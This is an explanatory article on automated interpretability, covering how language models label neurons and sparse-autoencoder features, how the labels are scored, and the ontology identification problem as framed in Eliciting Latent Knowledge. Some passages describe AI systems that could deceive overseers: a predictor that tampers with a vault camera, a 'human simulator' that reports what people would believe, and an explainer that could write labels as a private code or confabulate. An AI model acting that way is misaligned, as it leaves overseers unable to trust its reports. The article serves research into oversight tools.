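# Automated interpretability as an early trial of AI-assisted concept mapping

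## What AI-written labels are and why they bear on concept mapping

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another language model respond to. The descriptions are short, such as "possessive 's" and "numbers after quotes", which both come from a public database. "Label" is a plainer word for them than "explanation", the term papers in the field often use, because most of them don't explain much. Large-scale work of this kind dates from May 2023, when OpenAI released labels that its model GPT-4 had written for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model.

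Researchers want labels mainly to help them look inside a model for things its output may not show, such as bias or deception. Labelling is also a small case of concept mapping, which means working out which human concept, if any, each of an AI system's internal concepts corresponds to. Researchers already have results from labelling. More advanced systems may come to represent the world in concepts that people do not share, so someone will have to map them, and one hope is that AI assistants will do it.

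### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last list to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A neuron is a single computing unit in the model, with one activation per token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages where its activation is highest.

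This often disappoints because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A common hypothesis about the cause is superposition. A network has a use for more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons and uses the same neurons in many patterns. It can get away with this because any one token involves only a few of the concepts. If that is right, the patterns are a better thing to label than the neurons. Bricken and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network whose training teaches it to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item in the dictionary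 is a feature, and the hope is that each feature stands for one concept. In symbols:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of activations for one token, **b** is a fixed offset, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* (its pattern across the neurons), and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active on the token. Training penalises both the gap between **x** and the rebuilt version and the total size of the *f*ᵢ. The second penalty pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to exactly zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. The dictionary has more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues focused mostly on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

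One of those features fires on text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is only 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. In several places the feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature fires there instead. Bricken and colleagues also tried an intervention, changing an internal activation to see how the model's output would change. They held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and the model produced text that fitted the label. No neuron in the layer responds specifically to Arabic script. The nearest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

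"Arabic script" is therefore about as good as labels get, yet it doesn't fit many of the weak activations and doesn't indicate the gaps. Bricken and colleagues picked this feature because a computer can easily check which alphabet a character belongs to, and most features have no such check.

### Why people do not write the labels

In the same study one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons by hand without knowing which were which, an approach the paper calls "labor intensive". Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. At one minute per feature, a single reader would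 still need roughly a century of full-time work to get through the rest.

The same study also shows that feature labels, however much labour goes into them, can't describe everything in the layer studied, because the dictionary captures only part of it. The usual measure of how well a dictionary rebuilds activations is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average. Templeton and colleagues report an FVE of at least 0.65, so the dictionary missed up to about a third of the variation in that layer.

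So language models write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through the subject model (the model whose internals they wanted to label) and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it had fired, and gave the passages to an explainer, the language model that writes the label. One feature fired on "want to quickly circle back", on "were forced to retreat" and on a sentence about the term "regression". The explainer labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal. A person given a few minutes would probably have written something similar. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features.

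The explainer in this procedure reads passages and guesses what they have in common, without seeing the computation that made the feature fire. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAEVerbalizer* that labelling still relies mainly on this kind of observation and that the results are superficial. Their system trains a model to describe a feature from its direction alone. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that interventions are the other established source of evidence. They show what a feature does to the output, which the passages cannot.

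Labels are cheap to generate, but public databases of them can still be incomplete. *Follow the Features* (2026) describes a method that picks out the features that matter most for choosing training data. The researchers looked up their top four features in Neuronpedia, a public database of labels. One had no label, and three, including that one, had no recorded activations, so nobody could check whether a label fitted. Only one of the four had both a label and activations. The researchers also describe the cost of generating labels as a barrier. This makes sense even at $200 per million, because somebody has to set up the whole pipeline for each new model and dictionary.

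### The ontology identification problem

An ontology is the set of concepts with which a system describes the world. People use concepts such as diamond, room and robber. A trained network's ontology develops during training, without anyone choosing it, and may be quite different. People state their values in human terms ("keep the diamond safe", "do not hurt anyone"), but the system's predictions and plans use its own concepts. Anyone who wants the system to respect those values therefore has to find what the human terms refer to in the system's ontology, which is called the ontology identification problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised it years before Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) restated it for modern trained networks in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

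In their example, an AI system operates the locks and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to leave the diamond in place. Some of those plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video still looks fine. If the predictor gets the video right because the camera will show a false picture, the tampering must be represented somewhere in its computation, and the task is to extract that information.

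People might think of the diamond's location as one item with a few possible values: inside the vault, inside a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor may instead represent what is at every point in space, with no single item for the diamond's location. In this case, a question-answering component can easily translate by finding the diamond among the points and checking which of the human values its coordinates fall under. Christiano and colleagues call a component that works like this a direct translator.

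Training might instead produce what they call a human simulator. It works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that as its answer. Its answers match the direct translator's whenever people can tell what happened, so training on cases that people have judged correctly gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for a human watcher to detect, which is the case the exercise is meant to address.

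The difference in coordinates is a deliberately simple example of a mismatch. An AI might also work with atoms where people work with solid objects, or forecast events using principles about memes and sociology without referring to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messier differences, where a person would not recognise the network's internal structure as an abstraction at all, but they did not claim that these would occur. They thought language models might mostly use the same concepts as people, and might become harder to understand as they passed human ability.

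Christiano and colleagues want the translation to give right answers only to questions that already mean something to people and have a clear answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An AI that attributes flu to viruses would not have to teach virology to overseers who still believe in miasma. Even so, Christiano and colleagues saw trouble for interpretability research. If one neuron stood for "the diamond is in the room", anybody could read it off. In the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and a reporting system can then easily make up the structure that its evaluators are looking for. In labelling, the same fault is called confabulation, which means an explainer's fluent but false statement about the thing it describes. Christiano and colleagues asked how interpretability researchers "(or the tools they build)" are supposed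 to decide which interpretation is correct, and this is still the main question for automated labelling.

### The proposal to leave the mapping to AI assistants

One response is that AI assistants can solve this for people. By the time AI systems have really strange concepts, assistants will be capable enough to study those systems and explain them in terms people understand. OpenAI gave a version of this argument in 2023 as its reason for automating labels. The company wrote, "We want to automate the alignment research work itself," and said one strength of the method is that it "scales with the pace of AI development". As assistants improve, the labels should improve too, without anyone having to invent a new technique.

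Christiano and colleagues had already considered a similar idea, in which assistants speed up science until human concepts catch up with the AI's. They granted, for the sake of argument, that the assistants would be honest, but objected that training a network to explain something may take far more resources than training one to predict it. For example, they thought it very plausible that a system that could break down *why* a protein folds as it does would need significantly more resources than a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Assistants built with resources similar to the AI's could then fall short of the system they were meant to explain.

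People and their assistants could also skip the science and examine the finished network directly. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this approach, because the true correspondence between the network's parts and everyday reality might "click into place" once somebody found it. But that possibility was not enough for them, and they wanted an account of how anyone would recognise a correct correspondence in any network.

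They wanted a method that works in the worst case. Leaving the mapping to AI assistants is more of a bet on what will happen in practice. Such a bet can have a track record, and AI labelling is the closest thing to one.

### How good a trial labelling is

AI labelling closely resembles concept mapping in the ways that matter most. An explainer gets evidence about an internal item that nobody designed and has to name the human concept it stands for, if there is one. Researchers can then score the label by comparing what it implies with activations they have already recorded. They give the label and some fresh text to another language model, the simulator, which predicts the activations that the label implies. The explanation score measures how well these predictions fit the real activations. Two other scores need less compute. In detection, a judge model decides whether a text contains what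 the label describes. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a text are instances of it. Researchers can run all of this on millions of units, so they need not rely on a few attractive examples. They can also swap in a stronger explainer while keeping everything else fixed. Few other parts of alignment research allow such a direct test of whether better assistants do better work.

The trial is only partial, mostly because the concepts are so familiar. Anthropic's summary of the Claude 3 Sonnet work lists features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in code. Templeton and colleagues open their analysis with four features, chosen for their straightforward interpretations, that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Even the more abstract features they highlight, such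 as deception and power-seeking, concern things people have talked about for centuries. An explainer trained on most of the internet should be good at naming them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some neurons might stand for concepts "that humans don't understand or have words for", and there is much less evidence about those. Feldhus and Kopf point out that older methods, which tested a network against a fixed list of human concepts, could miss concepts the network had learned on its own. Free-text labels remove the need for a fixed list, but an explainer still has to use words people already have.

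Labelling differs from concept mapping in two further ways, which may make it easier. First, the explainer has usually been far larger than its subject. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, list the subject, GPT-2 XL, at 1.5 billion parameters and repeat an estimate of about 1.75 trillion for the explainer, GPT-4. An assistant that studies a system more advanced than itself will not have that advantage. Second, labelling starts from a unit and looks for words, whereas locating a human value in a network means starting from words and looking for units. A complete and accurate set of labels would serve both purposes, since one could search it for "diamond", but if a search of an incomplete set found nothing, the concept might be missing from the network or only from the labels.

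So failures in this trial should count for more than successes. If language models cannot reliably name familiar concepts inside smaller models, there is little reason to trust them with unfamiliar concepts inside larger ones. Success would not show that they can handle the harder case. But some failures are not the explainer's fault. A polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short description, and a good label can score low or a bad one high. Atkinson and Feucht place the main difficulty before labelling starts, because researchers do not yet know which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take.

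Researchers have tested labels in several ways. The most common is to score how well a label predicts activations, and some studies add controls to check whether a high score depends on the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses two stricter tests. One checks whether a neuron fires on all the inputs its label describes and no others, which invites a search for counterexamples. The other checks whether intervening on the neuron changes the output as the label implies. Other researchers check whether each unit has a single meaning for a label to capture. More recently, researchers have trained models to describe whole activations. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other rebuilds the activation from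 that text. Researchers also use tasks where they know the right answer beforehand, often because they built it in.

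## How well labels predict activations

If a label is right, someone who reads it should be able to predict when the unit will fire on new text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which presented OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL, turned this idea into a score. Most later scores are variants of its method or substitutes that need less compute.

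### From texts to a score

The procedure, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, has four steps for each neuron:

1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts as a list of tokens, with the activation next to each one, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the label and some scoring texts to a simulator (GPT-4 again), which predicts the neuron's activation on every token without seeing the real values.
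4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

The correlation is the ordinary Pearson coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here *a*ₜ is the real activation on token *t*, *â*ₜ is the simulator's prediction, and the bars mark averages over all tokens in all the scoring texts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

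EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a neuron does the same, and the model is given the text "don't stop until the next stop", with each word counted as one token. The neuron has two candidate labels, a correct one and "the word 'stop'", which is partly wrong because it leaves out the context.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | Predicted from "the word 'stop'" |
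|---|---|---|---|
| don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| until | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| next | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| *Average* | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The real activations differ from their average by −2, 7, 0, −2, −2 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 62. For the correct label, the predictions differ from their average by −1, 5, −1, −1, −1 and −1, with squares adding up to 30. Multiplying the two lists token by token and adding the products gives 42, so

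$$r = \frac{42}{\sqrt{62 \times 30}} \approx 0.97$$

For the broad label, the differences are −2, 4, −2, −2, −2 and 4. Their squares add up to 48 and the products to 36, so

$$r = \frac{36}{\sqrt{62 \times 48}} \approx 0.66$$

The simulator guessed 6 where the real activation was 9, but this did not lower the score, because correlation does not depend on scale. More worryingly, the broad label kept two thirds of its score. If the text had ended in "town" instead of a second "stop", both labels would have led to the same predictions and scored 0.97. EleutherAI calls simulation "biased toward recall" because an overly broad label loses points only if the scoring texts include the cases it wrongly covers.

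Bills and colleagues also considered a stricter score. It replaces the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change, compared with replacing every activation with the neuron's average. This takes a lot of computation, and they found correlation a reasonable stand-in. They also worried that GPT-4 might write labels that worked as a code, useful to another copy of GPT-4 but meaningless to people. So they compared the scores with human preferences and found that people preferred the higher-scoring labels.

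### Low scores for neurons

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took this score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour in its top-activating texts. It also said that most of these neurons were "not very interesting" and that the "vast majority" of its labels scored poorly. The average score was 0.147 in layer 10 and lower in deeper layers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is 64% for a score of 0.8 and about 2% for a score of 0.147.

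GPT-4 could raise its scores somewhat by thinking of possible counterexamples, looking at the neuron's activations on them and revising the label. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

Even these averages come from scoring texts that favor the labels. Random texts would best show how well a label predicts activations in ordinary writing, but most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of manageable size may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of random texts and some of the texts where the neuron fires most strongly. These scores were higher than the random-only ones, but they mostly measure whether a label distinguishes a neuron's strongest activations from no activation, and a label can do that while describing only one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings.

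Bills and colleagues tested whether the low scores were due to GPT-4 or to the neurons by changing what GPT-4 had to label. They started from a random direction (a weighted combination of neurons), labelled it and simulated its activations. Then, keeping the simulated activations fixed, they adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched them better, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons there. About 98.5% of the neurons scored below 0.718.

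So GPT-4 could write labels that predicted activations well when the direction was easy to describe. We learn much less about GPT-2 XL, because the search selected directions that scored well, and a direction can match a neat English phrase without the model using it for anything.

### From neurons to features

Sparse autoencoders avoid most of this circularity. They are trained without regard to how well labels would score, so high scores for their features are better evidence that the model's own concepts can be put into words.

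The 2023 Anthropic study that found the Arabic-script feature compared features with neurons in several ways. In one comparison, Adam Jermyn rated the interpretability of each unit blind, on a scale from 0 to 14. His ratings covered the whole range of each unit's activations, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when a reader sees only its top examples. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it.

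The researchers then had Claude write labels and predict activations from them, again across the whole range, and its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude read a label and judged which tokens the unit would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful extra evidence because it tests whether labels also predict a unit's effect on the model's output.

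However, the advantage depended on the choice of passages. Features in that study typically fired on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. When the researchers reweighted the test passages to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary text, many of the features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The reweighting put almost all the weight on passages where the feature does not fire, so even a low rate of false positives was enough to ruin a good label's score.

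Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet repeated the comparison on a far larger model, using 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Features again scored higher on average. Most features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons, since for 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

### Detection and fuzzing

Dictionaries with millions of features made simulation too expensive. A simulator has to produce a number for every token, while a judge can assess a whole passage in one word. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Simulating token by token would cost $18,700. Reading off all the predictions at once would reduce this to $3,600, but it requires internal probabilities that companies with leading closed models do not provide.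 Detection would cost $588 and fuzzing $676.

Detection uses whole passages without marks. Paulo and colleagues took 100 passages where the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it was not. In fuzzing, a passage counts as correct only if every marked token fits the label. If the label is about positions in American football, a sentence with "tight end" marked is correct, but a sentence about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked is not. The score for both tests is essentially the share of right answers, so guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1. When a test has more passages of one kind than the other, researchers often use balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on each kind.

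Paulo and colleagues had a conceptual reason for the change as well as the cost. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they thought a good label should first of all separate the passages where it fires from those where it doesn't. Researchers usually ran simulation with little attention to the inactive passages.

The same label can get very different scores on different tests. One feature fired on phrases such as "is needed" and was labelled "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked verbs fitted it, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear everywhere and the label doesn't specify enough of the context. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A judge can easily see that the marked text is part of a web address, but a simulator has to predict which parts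 of the address the feature fires on.

Researchers do not seem to have lost much by using the cheaper methods. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well labels fitted passages for 81 features. The rank correlation with these human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Detection and fuzzing take little enough compute to cover the whole activation range, so they also exposed a weakness in the original recipe, in which the explainer is given only the top examples. From the top examples of one feature, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, but the feature also fired on "buff" and on "Buffy", the television character. A label written from passages across the whole range included these, and its fuzzing score was 0.95 instead of 0.80. But a wider sample can also hide the pattern. For a feature to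 do with food and leftovers, the wide sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57, while the top examples led to a clear one that scored 0.89. Overall, the wide sample scored slightly higher, with a median of 0.77 against 0.73.

### How far features beat neurons

Paulo and colleagues used both scores to compare features with neurons in two open models. These are the medians:

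| Units labelled | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Features with a random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token as firing, which helped the neurons' scores somewhat. Even so, the labels for Llama's neurons were barely better than random ones. Feature labels were clearly better, though a judge using a typical one still got about a quarter of the answers wrong in Gemma. On simulation, feature labels had a median score of about 0.3. Labels that a person wrote for 100 features scored a little higher, at 0.36, so the low score is not mainly due to the explainer.

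More recent work has weakened the case against neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned dictionaries like sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. They measured how easily a unit's active passages can be told apart from others, and did not score labels. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on passages where the units fired most strongly, but worse on passages from the whole activation range. In late layers, more than half of all transcoder activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

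*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also found that tracing a model's computations through neurons takes no more units than tracing them through sparse autoencoder features. Both results are consistent with the table, which used the whole activation range. Together they suggest that many neurons have a clear main meaning, and that the difficulty in predicting activations from labels comes mostly from the weaker activations.

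### How to read a score

Detection has become a standard score for comparing dictionaries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of it in a benchmark run on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 and average simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705 for the small model Pythia-160M, depending on the collection of text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average fuzzing score of 0.838, calculated from results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small, but a rule that never read the labels scored higher.

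These numbers are on different scales. Guessing gives 0 on simulation but 0.5 on detection and fuzzing, so a detection score of 0.67 is only about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Scores with the same name can also be hard to compare. Van der Ben and colleagues report simulation averages about twice the median that Paulo and colleagues found, but the two teams used different subject models, passages and simulators.

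Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such choices affect simulation scores. On Pythia-160M, the random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the design of the sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten features that scored highest with one random draw of passages had no reliable overlap with the top ten from another. Averages over a few hundred features were fairly steady, so it is reasonable to say that feature labels in general predict activations moderately well. But the score of any one label is a rough measurement, and anyone relying on a particular label should score it several times on different passages.

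A label with a decent score can also perform very poorly in practice, because active passages make up a far larger share of the tests than of ordinary text. Suppose a label has a detection score of 0.75, with errors split evenly between misses and false alarms, and its feature fires in one passage in a thousand. Paulo and colleagues say most features are rarer than that. Among a million ordinary passages, a judge using the label would find 750 of the 1,000 where the feature fires, but would also accept about 250,000 where it doesn't. The feature would fire in only about one in 330 of the accepted passages. Such a label gives a person some idea of what the feature is about, but would be almost useless for predicting when it will fire.

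The inactive passages are usually easy to identify, too, because a random passage is unlikely to contain the word a feature responds to. The test therefore cannot show whether the feature needs that word in a particular context. The broad label for the "stop" neuron would pass nearly every time. To catch the mistake, researchers have to deliberately look for passages that contain the word but don't activate the neuron.

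A label could predict a unit's activations perfectly without showing what the unit does in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might lead later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the same label would predict its activations equally well either way. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring label describes only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. This matters for safety work because the situations people most want to understand may be unlike any of the texts used for scoring.

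Label scores also only weakly predict how useful features are for controlling a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. They ranked the autoencoders by average label score and by how well their features worked for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.298, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This means the autoencoder with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link disappeared when they kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which were also the best for steering.

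## Whether the scores measure the label at all

A high score is evidence for a label only if a wrong label, or no label, would have scored lower. Researchers check this with controls that keep the scoring procedure but remove something the score is supposed to depend on. In several cases, the score has hardly fallen.

### Counting marks instead of reading labels

In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Chen scored public test items with simple rules that use neither the label nor the text. The largest test used fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 passages where the feature fires and five where it doesn't, and a judge decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the label.

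The software that builds these runs also has to mark tokens in the inactive passages, and it marks too many. In an active passage, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum. In each inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in an active passage, rounded up, and that average includes tokens below the 0.3 threshold. Suppose a feature's activations in a passage are 10, 5, 2 and 1, and zero elsewhere. The software marks only the 10 and the 5, but if the other active passages are similar, it marks four tokens in every inactive passage. In Chen's runs, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

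A rule can therefore output "no" when a passage has the number of marks that inactive passages get, and "yes" otherwise. Chen measured the rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on active and inactive passages.

If all five inactive passages in a run have four marks, and 18 of the 20 active passages have fewer than four while the other two have four, the rule accepts 18 of the 20 active passages and rejects all five inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is then ½(0.9 + 1) = 0.95. A rule that always answered "yes" would be right on 20 of the 25 passages, but its balanced accuracy would be ½(1 + 0) = 0.5.

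Over the 500 features, counting marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language-model judges, which had the labels.

The counting rule has an unfair advantage because it requires knowing how many marks the inactive passages get. Chen tried a second rule that doesn't use this information and rejects the passages with the most marks in the run. It scored 0.905, and on 500 new features it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the judges. On the newer model Gemma 2 2B, there were too few runs to tell whether the second rule scored higher than the judges. Neuronpedia keeps the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks by running a published version of the scoring software. That version reproduced the stored order of the passages in every run, which is good evidence that the marks are right.

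Other test sets have similar faults. The current version of EleutherAI's software always marks the same position in an inactive passage, and a rule based only on that position scores 0.978. Detection avoids the problem because its passages have no marks.

Simulation also has cues that can raise the score without the label. Neuronpedia cuts its active passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token 91% of the time. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. Models can learn to use such patterns. When Chen trained a small model on these passages without labels, it scored 83% as high as the same model trained with labels.

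OpenAI's mixture of top and random texts has a different weakness. A predictor can get a fair score just by knowing which texts are which. Take two texts of three tokens each, with activations of 0, 6, 0 and 0, 0, 0. The averages are 2 and 0. Predicting 2 for every token of one text and 0 for every token of the other gives a correlation of 0.45, without any information about which token the neuron fires on. In general, a predictor that knows each text's true average scores

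$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variation between texts}}{\text{total variation}}}$$

For the two short texts, this is √(6/30), or about 0.447. Chen found an average of 0.288 on 400 of OpenAI's neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator with the labels.

No real simulator has access to the true averages, so 0.288 is a ceiling for predictors that treat all the tokens in a text alike. A cruder rule, which predicts 1 throughout the five top texts (listed first in OpenAI's files) and 0 everywhere else, scored 0.227. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it could not have used it, and the score should partly reflect how well a label distinguishes between texts. If a neuron fires on Korean, its label should predict high activations in Korean texts. But a score of 0.160 on these texts is no evidence that the label helps predict *which* tokens a neuron fires on.

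### What happens without the cues

A judge might not use an available cue. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that active and inactive passages had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001, so it had presumably been judging by the labels and the text. The other judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the marks, since it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. Those passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate fell by only about 4 points on them.

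For simulation, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random positions, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the passage. The test covered 49 features, with five active and five random passages for most of them. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. The average correlation between its predictions and the activations was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

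This is strong evidence that a label score *can* measure the label. The same control worked on OpenAI's 400 neurons, where Jev scored 0.197 with GPT-4's labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones. So the labels contain information, even though a rule that ignores them can score higher on a badly designed test.

Many papers use scores only to rank features or dictionaries, and a cue that raised every score equally would not change those rankings. Chen ranked the 49 features by Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages and again on the natural ones. The rank correlation was 0.732, and a test planned in advance did not show that the cue had changed the order. But when Chen planted a cue in half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials. Nobody has shown that the published rankings are wrong, but this test could easily have missed the problem.

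### Random networks and random directions

Even a score that depends on the label may not show that the subject model has learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights, which are useless at predicting text. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the labels by fuzzing. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word gave a different input each time.

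For the largest model, the random copies' scores overlapped with the trained network's, while the control scored near chance. The smallest model's random copies scored relatively low, which fits Anthropic's 2023 study, where label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The random copies can do this well because even a random network turns a given word into a fairly consistent pattern, which the autoencoder can pick out. One feature of an untrained network fired on the word "papers", and its label correctly mentioned that word. A high score for that label is correct, but it doesn't show that the network had learned what papers are. Another feature, from a copy with random weights, fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

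Heap and colleagues found a difference between the networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top passages. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires only on "papers" and higher for one that responds to many words. In the random copies, entropy stayed low in every layer. In the trained models it rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. These features matter most for concept mapping, since naming a feature that responds to a single word takes little understanding. Heap and colleagues object that an average score hides what autoencoders find only in trained models, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra there.

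Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In another, they set the part that determines which inputs activate each feature to random values and kept it fixed. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each version and judged whether each feature was active in 100 passages, half of which activated it. In Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.90 accuracy, and the one with nearly random directions averaged 0.88. In the second randomized version, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

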